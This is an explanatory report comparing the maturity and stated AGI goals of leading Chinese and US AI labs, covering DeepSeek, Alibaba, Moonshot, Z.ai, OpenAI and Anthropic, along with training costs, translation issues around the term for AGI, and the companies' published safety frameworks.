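# How the Chinese and US AI industries compare in maturity and stated goals

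## Which companies are being compared, and what does a mature AI industry mean?

The United States and China are home to nearly all of the companies that train the world's most capable AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. US companies had a clear lead in the early 2020s. Chinese companies have since come much closer, although US export controls keep them from buying or using the best chips and chipmaking tools. Leading firms in both countries say their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Estimates of the gap between the two industries range from a few percent to a lag of eight months or more, partly because they measure different things.

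A lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains its own large models. Thirteen labs matter most for this comparison, of which five are US-owned and eight are Chinese.

### The US labs

OpenAI, based in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. It sells subscriptions and charges other businesses for access to its models through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests. A non-profit foundation controls the company. Microsoft, a major investor, had put in $14 billion by early 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*.

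Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its models are called Claude, its customers are largely businesses and programmers, and its major investors include Amazon and Google.

Google DeepMind is based in London, but it counts as a US lab because Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns it. Google builds DeepMind's Gemini models into its search engine, phones and cloud service (computing power that customers rent over the internet).

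Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and pays for its AI work out of advertising. Its best-known models are the Llama series.

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 to build the chatbot Grok, and his rocket company SpaceX absorbed it in February 2026. Some recent coverage, including ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), uses the name SpaceXAI.

### The Chinese labs

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which still paid for all of its work in early 2025. It offers a free chatbot and sells API access. It took outside investment in 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) traced the latest round through company registration records, which show that one investment partnership holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. The internet company Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL contributed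 the most, about 9.6% of the round each, which works out to under 2% of the company. The state-owned operator China Mobile contributed slightly less, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* also lists powerful state-backed institutions among the investors.

Alibaba is a listed e-commerce and cloud company. It trains the Qwen models, runs a consumer app of the same name, and earns money when businesses run AI on its cloud.

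Yang Zhilin, who had researched AI at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot in Beijing in 2023. The company sells access to its Kimi models. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent and the investment firms IDG Capital and HSG among its owners, along with China Mobile and the delivery company Meituan, which both joined in May 2026. Moonshot plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026).

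Z.ai, which many sources still call Zhipu, began as a Tsinghua University spinoff in 2019. It makes the GLM models and sells them mainly to businesses and programmers. Alibaba, Tencent and several state-led funds invested before its stock market listing.

MiniMax, in Shanghai, is another listed start-up. Besides language models it sells a video generator, Hailuo, and a companion app, Talkie.

ByteDance, the private company that created TikTok, offers the Doubao chatbot and a cloud service, Volcano Engine. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games business, trains the Hunyuan models. Baidu, the search company, entered the field earlier than the other two. It demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 and then, as ChinaTalk recounts, waited months for a government licence to open the service to the public. Baidu also runs a robotaxi business, Apollo Go.

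Ownership of these companies overlaps a good deal. Tencent competes with DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai but has also invested in all three, and Alibaba has backed two of them. Google likewise competes with Anthropic and has invested in it. The eight Chinese labs are therefore not all independent of one another, and neither are the US labs.

### A short chronology

- 7 October 2022: The US government imposes its first broad controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China.
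- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, a low-cost reasoning model that shakes stock markets worldwide.
- January 2026: Z.ai lists in Hong Kong on the 8th, as TechNode reported, and MiniMax follows a day later.
- July 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K3, which comes close to the best US models on some tests.
- 19 November 2026: A US rule on overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies takes effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

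### How a large model is made

A large model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions. Its behavior depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means finding good values for them.

In the first stage, pretraining, engineers feed the network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of text and code. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token a little more probable. After enough repetitions, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, and doing that well takes a lot of factual knowledge.

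A common rule of thumb gives the cost:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP (arithmetic operations), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish in about 17 days, while a thousand would need nearly six months. Slower chips lengthen training in the same way, which is why chip controls have an effect.

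Strictly, N counts only the parameters that the network uses for each token. Engineers exploit this with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a small part of a much larger network. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives this design as one reason MiniMax and Moonshot could build world-class models with far less compute. A model's total parameter count, such as Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, is therefore a poor guide to what it cost to train.

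A newly pretrained network is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions or solving problems. Engineers usually train it next on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass a set of tests. A grader, which may be software, another model or a person, scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes much of the computation, so this stage also needs many chips.

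Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. The matching rule of thumb is 2 × N operations per token, or about 200 billion for the model in the example. That is tiny compared with the computation needed for training, but it recurs with every token for every user. A lab with a popular model can easily need more chips for inference than it needed for training. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, demand strained its computing capacity, according to China Money Network.

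Distillation reduces the cost of the expensive middle part. A lab collects the outputs of another model, usually a stronger one, and trains its own model to reproduce them. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the trial and error, so the lab gets the results for the price of its requests. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) points out that labs everywhere do this to some extent, for instance to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The dispute between the two countries is over Chinese labs that, according to Anthropic and OpenAI, distil US models without permission.

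After training a model, a lab can keep the parameters on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them. A model with published parameters is called open-weight, and anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. Brookings and DW both use the looser term "open-source", but most of these releases leave out the training data, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, while most leading US models are not. Google and OpenAI have published the open-weight models Gemma and GPT-OSS, but both are smaller than the companies' best models.

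### AGI and superintelligence

AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, but people seem to define the term differently. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has described it as able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities. ChinaTalk, which quotes him, defines it much more strictly, as systems that can surpass people in essentially every relevant cognitive domain.

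Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Wu calls it artificial superintelligence, or ASI. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) quotes a speech in which Wu treats AGI as a starting point on the way to ASI.

Official English can also be misleading. When the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), announced the November rule on overseas computing, it used the term "super intelligence (SI) chips" for the same advanced computing chips that lawyers and reporters describe in ordinary terms. The phrase is not evidence that anyone has built a superintelligence.

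### A Chinese phrase with two English meanings

The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean either general-purpose AI or AGI. *Tongyong* means "general" or "all-purpose", and *rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence". General-purpose AI handles many kinds of task, as ChatGPT already does. A translation that picks the wrong meaning can hide an ambition to build AGI or suggest one that isn't there.

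For example, China's 15th Five-Year Plan, a very long document from March 2026, includes half a sentence in which the planners undertook to "explore development paths" for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. A post on the forum LessWrong reported this under the title *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. A commenter said that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" might be a better translation. Someone replied that this "certainly changes things."

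Professional analysts had the same difficulty. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the line the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, though it notes that the verb "explore" is cautious. But Chan finds the same phrase in the 2017 national AI plan, in a passing mention of mathematical models and theories. If the phrase means AGI in 2026, it is hard to see why it didn't in 2017, and if it did, the 2026 reference is not the first.

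Specialists disagree about whether the Chinese term means "general purpose AI" or "AGI", even within Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The translator of CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* chose "general purpose AI" on the grounds that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system. But William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at CSET, told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that their team had read thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese term and "AGI" used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They add that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised as AGI. This is good evidence of where the term came from and how researchers use it, but weaker evidence of what officials mean by it when they draft plans.

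Chinese official media have tried to explain the term, but its meaning is still in doubt. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, translates this as "general artificial intelligence" and notes that both other renderings are in use. An article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* then contrasted general AI with specialised AI that can do only one job. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate takes this contrast as proof that the leadership meant only versatile software. But the passage Chan reproduces from the article also equates general AI with "strong AI" and describes it as generalising as a person does, so it supports either reading.

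Company founders are less ambiguous. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek used the English letters when he said "Our destination is AGI", and Wu explained what he meant. The ambiguity is mostly in government texts, where "general AI" is the safer English translation unless the writer defines the term.

### Four kinds of maturity

Economists usually call an industry mature when its growth has slowed and a few established firms share steady profits. Neither country's AI industry is anywhere near that, so it is more useful to ask how far each has developed. That question has four parts.

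Capability is what the best models can do. Researchers measure it by test scores, or by the lag between a US model reaching some level and the first Chinese model reaching it. Compute is the chips and data centres that labs can use for training and inference. Talent is the supply of researchers and engineers, including where they trained and whether they stay. Business covers customers, revenue and investment, and whether the revenue covers the cost of computing.

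A company can lead on one of these four measures and trail on another. DeepSeek rattled US technology companies in January 2025, when it had no outside investors. Moonshot had a model near the top of the world rankings in July 2026 but too little computing power to serve everyone who wanted it. Meta has far more money and chips than any Chinese start-up, but according to Brookings, Alibaba's Qwen models replaced its Llama models as the standard open models. The four measures do affect one another over time, since revenue buys chips and plentiful chips attract researchers, but a lead in one can take years to show up in the others.

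Brookings argues that Chinese developers are competing along different lines: efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into cars, phones and robots. These fit fairly easily within the four parts. Efficiency is capability relative to compute. Adoption and integration belong under business, but a free download adds a user without bringing in revenue, so an industry can lead in users while trailing badly in income.

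## What do Chinese AI companies say they are trying to build?

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot all present building AGI as their purpose. Alibaba, MiniMax and ByteDance also name AGI as a goal, alongside others such as selling cloud services or reaching as many users as possible. Baidu and Tencent talk mainly about products. This grouping is based on what founders, executives and senior researchers have said in interviews, in speeches and to investors. It is most certain for DeepSeek and Baidu, whose leaders have been blunt, and least certain for ByteDance.

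### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng gave his first public interview in May 2023, the month High-Flyer named its new lab DeepSeek. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, 于 (2023) asked Liang whether he would train a general model or one for a field such as finance, and he answered, "We're going to do AGI." He suspected that human thinking largely takes place in language, so a language model might develop into something like human intelligence. The lab would work on vision later, and it would do research and leave applications to others. Liang doubted that he could find a commercial reason for this, since basic research has such a low return on investment.

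Three years later, as DeepSeek was raising outside capital for the first time, Liang gave prospective investors much the same message. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* reported on 22 May 2026 that he had told them he would put open-source AGI research ahead of commercialisation. The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, gives the same account and adds that DeepSeek did not comment on the record. According to an unnamed source in the South China Morning Post's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*, he returned to AGI repeatedly during an online meeting that month.

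An apparent transcript of that meeting spread across the Chinese internet in late July 2026. DeepSeek has not authenticated it. Fan and Li (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg had not verified it and that DeepSeek had not immediately replied to questions. The Low Down, a newsletter that translated part of the exchange from an unofficial recording, warns that the speaker never confirmed it.

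The transcript also exists in more than one version. Wu (2026), in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, translated a version that the news site Tencent Tech had edited into 118 remarks, while Sinocism (2026) translated another outlet's version. In one of the 118 remarks, Liang seems to call "not open-sourcing" a concession, which contradicts what he says several times elsewhere, and Wu suspects a transcription error. The exact wording of any one line may therefore be unreliable.

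The gist is more trustworthy, because some accounts were published before the transcript. *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (Liu, 2026), published on 18 June, described a "four-hour meeting" about Liang's determination to reach AGI. Most later coverage adds little confirmation. The Standard, for example, carried a Reuters summary of a Yicai report that was itself based on the transcript.

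Liang seems almost indifferent to users. In Wu's translation, he recalls that DeepSeek suddenly gained a great many of them around the Spring Festival, presumably in early 2025 when R1 came out, and did not try to keep them or make money from them. He does not want to build the next ByteDance or Tencent. ChinaTalk's August 2026 analysis, *The DeepSeek Thesis*, adds that the lab considered shutting down its consumer products but kept them because their users were so loyal.

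The summaries disagree about whether Liang cares about selling to businesses. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026) says he is uninterested in both enterprise revenue and consumer traffic. In The Low Down's version, he says that sales to businesses matter because "we may have to live off it later", and that DeepSeek, unlike the old Bell Labs, explicitly has to make money.

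Liang described the route to AGI as a ladder on which each rung rests on the one below:

1. The language model itself.
2. Chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in steps before it answers.
3. Agents, which use software to carry out tasks.
4. Continual learning, in which a model goes on learning from its work after training has ended.
5. Models that research and develop their own successors.

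He places the industry at the third stage in 2026. He argues that models already outperform people when given a complete description of a problem and its context, but that employers can rarely supply one. In his view, a model that could spend two months in a company learning the job, as a new employee does, could replace everyone there. Embodied AI (robots) would follow. He expects these changes to be gradual, but faster towards the end.

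He acknowledged to investors that nobody, including DeepSeek, has found a method of continual learning that works. In the meantime, the lab builds each model to be useful first to its own researchers, because it expects this to speed up work on the next model. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in four hours of discussion.

The leak disrupted DeepSeek's second round of fundraising. Within days the company told some prospective investors that they would not be signing agreements as expected. Fan and Li's sources attributed this partly to Liang's frustration at online reports that he had admitted to a reliance on Nvidia chips and a persistent lag behind the United States. The pause lasted at most three months. By 22 October DeepSeek had completed a $15 billion round and was speeding up preparations for a Shanghai listing, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises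 $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

### Z.ai and Moonshot

Before Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, it told prospective shareholders that its founders had started the company in 2019 to pursue AGI in China. But its plans for the coming years were to improve its general-purpose models and the platform it sells them on, and to recruit staff. Most of what it told them was about its business with more than 8,000 institutional customers.

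Z.ai stated its goal more bluntly in June, as it planned a second listing, in Shanghai. RTHK's *Z.ai to use listing cash on AGI push as US gulf closes* (2026), a Reuters story of 25 June, reports that the company would spend the proceeds on pursuing AGI, though it had not disclosed how much it hoped to raise. "Our mission is to obtain AGI," said Zheng Qinkai, the technical lead of its coding-model team.

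Tang Jie, the company's founder and chief scientist, had gone into more detail on 10 January at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that Z.ai hosted with Tsinghua University. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates much of the event. Tang listed human capacities that models still lack: senses that work together, lasting memory, continual learning, and self-awareness. He thinks machine self-awareness is possible and worth exploring, and said AI might one day be conscious. His ambition is larger than any in Liang's transcript.

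Moonshot's Yang Zhilin spoke at the same summit, mostly about technical work on getting more out of each token of training data and handling longer texts. He ended with why anyone should keep developing AGI, and took his answer from a conversation with Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot. The answer was that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. This is an odd way to state a company's purpose, but Yang chose to close with it before his peers, so it belongs with the statements from DeepSeek and Z.ai.

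### Alibaba, MiniMax and ByteDance

Eddie Wu set out Alibaba's position in a September 2025 speech at Apsara, the annual conference of its cloud business in Hangzhou. He called AGI a starting point and described three stages on the way to artificial superintelligence.

In the first stage, AI learns from people by absorbing the written knowledge on the internet. In the second, it assists people by using tools and writing code to act in the world. Wu thought the industry had reached this stage. In the third, AI improves itself and overtakes people. Wu said this would require direct access to raw data from the physical world, whereas today AI gets mostly what people have chosen to write down. It would also have to learn for itself, including by improving its own training. Liang's stages lead to a similar result through continual learning.

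No other head of a large Chinese company has gone so far in public. But Wu was speaking to cloud customers, and Alibaba's long-term goal of superintelligence also gives them a reason to buy computing from it now. He said that superintelligence will need enormous data centres and that Alibaba plans to be one of the few companies running them. He also said that Alibaba would add to the 380 billion yuan it had already committed to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

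Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, sounds more modest. He said at AGI-Next that what people call AGI is really about rare problems, where a user has searched everywhere and found nobody who can help. In Geopolitechs' fuller translation, *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, he adds that he doesn't mind if Qwen is not the best in the world so long as it solves real problems.

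MiniMax has defined AGI with unusual care but declined to make it the company's mission. Mars Xue, a vice president, told the 2026 Shanghai Forum at Fudan University that from its first day the company had used "AGI" to mean an agent that can pass "generalized Turing Tests", which people conduct in pictures, video and sound as well as text. Xue (2026) described five levels of progress: models chat at the first, reason at the second, complete tasks as agents at the third, innovate at the fourth, and can run a complex organisation much as a chief executive does at the fifth. He thought models were close to the third level in coding.

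He said that every leading lab, including MiniMax, already uses its models heavily to build the next ones. But he ended by saying that the mission was to share the benefits with everyone, as in the slogan "Intelligence with Everyone", and not to become "a super-intelligent machine or system". The chief executive, Yan Junjie, is even more practical. In *How China Caught Up on AI*, a TIME feature (Campbell, 2026), he talks about revenue share, low costs and the importance of being a sustainable business.

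ByteDance's executives seldom discuss AGI in public. Seed, the division that trains its models, says it is searching for new approaches to general intelligence. In early 2025 it set up Seed Edge, a long-term research programme for work too speculative for the product teams. AGI is therefore one of the company's aims, but unlike Liang, ByteDance's leaders have not publicly ranked it above their other businesses.

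### Companies that aim at applications

Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who now runs an AI institute at Tsinghua, has said that most Chinese AI companies work on applications. This is surely true by number of companies. Campbell puts the total at more than 5,300, and only a handful train their own large models.

Among the leaders of the large labs, Baidu's founder, Robin Li, most clearly rejects AGI as a goal. "I don't think about AGI a lot," he told TIME for a January 2026 feature. He said Baidu trains models to solve the problems of its own applications, and he saw no point in one super-smart AI that could be "everything for everyone". His objection is that a company should start from what its products need, not that AGI is out of reach or too expensive for Baidu.

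Tencent's position is similar, although its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI. In his first public appearance in the job, at AGI-Next, Yao said that a big question for Tencent was how AI can deliver real value to users, according to Geopolitechs' translation. He gave the example of somebody asking what to eat today. A larger model hardly improves the answer, while it helps much more to know that the weather is cold, what the person's spouse likes and what the two of them discussed on Tencent's WeChat last week. Yao is plainly interested in new research directions, but he described a product strategy for Tencent.

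Smaller firms have moved the same way. Campbell lists Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI as one of six "AI Tigers" that rose on the wave of investment after R1. In a public dialogue summarised by Fudan University, Lee spoke about AI agents for businesses, and start-ups were advised to look for areas that the giants have overlooked. The dialogue also included a forecast that AI able to complete 90% of human tasks would arrive within two or three years. Such AI would more than meet Wu's definition of AGI, so a company can evidently expect AGI soon without trying to build it itself.

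### How Chinese researchers rated their own chances

At the end of the AGI-Next panel, the moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that a Chinese company would be the world's leading AI company in three to five years. Only one of the four researchers who answered gave a number.

Yao thought the probability was "quite high". He argued that once somebody has shown that a technique works, Chinese teams reproduce it within months and often improve on it, as Chinese firms did with electric cars. But he said China would need its own lithography machines (which print the circuits on advanced chips), a market in which businesses pay properly for software, and above all more people willing to take risks on unproven ideas. Earlier in the discussion, he had picked OpenAI as the company most likely to lead the next change of method.

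Lin said 20%, and called even that very optimistic. His main reason was that US labs have far more computing power and can use much of it for next-generation research, while his own team uses most of its share to meet delivery commitments. Yang Qiang, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, was hopeful about consumer products but less so about sales to businesses. Tang acknowledged a gap in research and placed his hopes in a younger generation that takes more risks. In his talk he had warned that the distance to the United States "might still be widening", because US labs keep their best models closed. Geopolitechs gives a milder version, that the gap may not have narrowed. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) also reports a warning about the gap from that day.

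Some of the press presented Lin's figure as a consensus. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributes odds of less than 20% to researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups. In both translations, only Lin gives that figure, and Yao, speaking for Tencent, disagrees with him.

Lin called it "a dangerous question" and remarked that one is not supposed to pour cold water on such an occasion, which makes his low figure more believable. But pessimism can also help make a case for support. Tang went on to suggest that the government could help free up researchers' time, and the moderator closed by appealing for more capital and more chips. The panel also spoke in January, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 or Moonshot released Kimi K3. The question was about whether China would lead, so a researcher who gives China a one-in-five chance of leading may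 still expect his own lab to reach AGI a year or two after somebody else.

### How sincere are the statements?

A company can say it is pursuing AGI at no cost, and in 2026 doing so can bring in a lot of money. Liu reports that more than a hundred institutions were involved in DeepSeek's first funding round. Z.ai announced in late June that it would spend the proceeds of its next listing on AGI. Its shares had by then risen more than 2,000% since January, although RTHK links the surge to GLM-5.2's strong performance.

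Liang's stated aim did less to attract investors in 2023. He told Yu that the venture capitalists he had approached were wary of research because they wanted products on sale quickly and a way to cash out. He kept the aim even while it was putting investors off, which is better evidence that he meant it than anything he told investors in 2026.

Liang put 20 billion yuan of his own money into DeepSeek's first funding round, which raised about 50 billion. ChinaTalk finds it hard to doubt the conviction of someone who has staked so much. The investment is some evidence of conviction, but a founder who cared only about wealth might have made it too. It kept Liang in control of the company, according to the South China Morning Post, and the round more than doubled his fortune, to $36 billion, according to Fan and Li.

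DeepSeek's revenue is small compared with the money it has raised. The Information's *Deepseek* page reports revenue of about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026. 孔 (2026), in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* (roughly, "150 billion yuan raised in half a year: capital chases the 'technical idealist' Liang Wenfeng"), put the total from its two funding rounds at more than 150 billion yuan, about 300 times as much. A company focused on early profit would probably have earned more by now. Still, the seven-month revenue was already about ten times the total for 2025, and in The Low Down's translation, Liang raises the possibility of earning a few hundred million dollars from businesses this year.

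Liang has also moved a long way from an earlier principle, recalled by Sinocism's source, of no fundraising, no listing and no commercialisation. DeepSeek has since raised funds twice, and 孔 writes that it hired a chief financial officer in September and planned to file for a listing by the end of 2026. When an investor asked how he would balance research against the stock market, Liang replied that "we want it all". He said DeepSeek could survive by selling access to its models if technical progress stopped. Public shareholders may one day prefer that it rely on those sales even while progress continues.

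In a July 2024 interview that Reuters quotes in Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, Liang said that the hardest problems attract the best people and that AGI was still the goal. He seems to mean it, judging by the terms he set for investors. The firmest, according to Liu, was a promise not to poach DeepSeek's staff. ChinaTalk reports that researchers there can also spend about half their time on projects they choose. This uses scarce chips and makes sense mainly for a lab that is still looking for a missing idea.

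Other evidence about DeepSeek's goals is ambiguous. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) presents the company's plan to at least double every department as a step towards becoming a "driving force" in AGI, but a company preparing to sell more and go public would also expand this way. Liang also told investors that about half of his core researchers were labelling data, tedious work that improves the next model whatever its purpose.

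There is less evidence about the other labs. Tang's group at Tsinghua dropped two fields in which it was doing well to work on large models in 2019, three years before ChatGPT made them popular, so Z.ai's interest is at least not opportunistic. Alibaba's infrastructure spending is consistent with a belief in superintelligence, but the company can still rent its data centres to cloud customers if superintelligence never arrives. Baidu's aims are also ambiguous. Its robotaxis provide 250,000 rides a week, which matches what Robin Li says about applications, but Campbell reports that it also plans a computing cluster able to support "millions" of chips by 2030.

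## How do the stated goals of US labs differ from those of Chinese labs?

All five US labs say they are building AGI or superintelligence. Their leaders define it in different ways, but their descriptions are close to what Liang Wenfeng, Tang Jie and Eddie Wu say they want. US and Chinese labs differ more in what they say about the dangers of the technology and about each other's countries. On danger, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have gone much further than the rest, while Meta and xAI are in some ways closer to the Chinese labs.

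### OpenAI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a test of usefulness, and a system could pass it without thinking anything like people do.

OpenAI's official purpose, as set out in its articles of incorporation, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is not quite the same as building AGI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which quotes the articles and defends non-profit control of OpenAI, argues that any wish to build AGI must come second to that purpose. It also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

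OpenAI still gives the same mission in *Built for broad benefit*, from June 2026, but its leaders now treat building AI as a duty. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman wrote that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects AI to give people far more capability than steam engines or electricity did. He presents the main political question as whether a few people or many will hold the resulting power.

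OpenAI has been more willing to set dates for its research goals than for AGI itself. In October 2025 Altman said that the company wanted an AI system able to work as a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) gives one reason to be wary of focusing on a single milestone. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, had been a famous milestone for decades, but daily life barely changed when models passed it.

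### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". In a 2024 essay, he defined it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person working at a computer can do, and runs in millions of copies at once. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition sets a higher bar than OpenAI's, since most paid work does not require that level of intelligence.

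Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, uses the same phrase to describe "transformative AI". The company says it expects such systems to have arrived by 2028, and that its mission is to ensure humanity gets through the transition to them safely and beneficially.

Anthropic has to explain why it builds a technology it considers this dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that holding back would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, he adds that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and, if necessary, hold back their models. That argument justifies Anthropic's existence only if the company is more careful than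 whoever would take its place.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Its researchers made the most systematic attempt to define AGI in a 2023 paper, *Levels of AGI*, which grades systems by performance and breadth. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th. In April 2025, the company's safety researchers judged it plausible that a system at the 99th percentile would exist by 2030.

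Meta instead uses the term "personal superintelligence". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to give everyone their own to help them pursue their own aims. He contrasted this with companies that he said wanted to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work. According to SmarterX, an AI education company, he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* a year later that the important question was who gets to use superintelligence, not whether it arrives.

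xAI says its purpose is to understand the universe, which is a goal for science and hardly a definition of AGI. Elon Musk has been specific about dates instead. In January 2026 he said that AI might be smarter than any individual person by the end of that year, and by the end of 2027 at the latest. He has predicted this kind of thing before and moved the date, so his forecasts are better evidence of ambition than of timing.

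### The five points compared

| | US labs | Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the goal | Ranges from doing most paid work (OpenAI) to outdoing Nobel laureates (Anthropic) | Ranges from 80% of human capabilities (Alibaba) to Turing tests in several media (MiniMax); Baidu and Tencent set no such goal |
| Expected date | Mostly between 2026 and 2030 | Mostly none |
| Purpose | Science, medicine, growth and personal freedom; Anthropic adds a lead for democracies | Basic research (DeepSeek), human progress (Moonshot), cloud sales (Alibaba), wide access (MiniMax) |
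| Danger | All five have published risk rules; Anthropic and OpenAI propose limits on progress | Several have signed safety pledges; few publish test results |
| The other country | Anthropic calls for a longer lead over China; OpenAI has also warned of losing to it | Founders treat the US as the technical leader and a source of chips |

The definitions vary about as much within each country as between the two. Wu's 80% figure is less exact than it looks, because applying it requires first listing human capabilities and deciding how much each one counts. "Most economically valuable work" has a similar problem.

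Some of the definitions probably have a common origin. The five levels that Mars Xue of MiniMax described in 2026 are almost identical to the scale OpenAI showed its staff in July 2024: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators, organisations. DeepSeek's scale differs in the middle but ends with models that develop their own successors, much like OpenAI's automated researcher.

US and Chinese labs differ more clearly on dates. Liang places the industry at the third of his five stages without saying how long the last two will take. Chinese founders may be less sure of the timing, but US labs also have more reason to name a year. Anthropic wants Congress and the White House to act soon, and the date in the title of its paper *2028* makes that case more forceful.

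Companies in both countries describe the purpose of AGI in similar terms. OpenAI promises to distribute the benefits as widely as possible, and MiniMax's slogan is "Intelligence with Everyone". Anthropic differs in giving the technology a political purpose. It believes the country that builds the most capable systems first will shape the rules for their use, so it is very important that this country be a democracy.

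### What the companies have done about danger

Amodei has written about losing control of AI, its use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and severe economic disruption. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he warns that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may lack the maturity to use it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

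Chinese founders say far less about such risks. The risks do not come up in the apparent transcript of Liang's meeting with investors, and Yang Zhilin mentioned fear at AGI-Next only to say that it must not halt progress.

Claims are easy to make on this subject too, so it helps to look at what each company has published. The most relevant document is a frontier safety framework, in which a developer sets out in advance which capabilities would make a model too dangerous without better safeguards. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a company might test for one such capability. The company could ask novices to act out the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and measure how much more often the helped group succeeds. Under the framework, the company then uses the result to decide whether to continue developing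 the model or release it.

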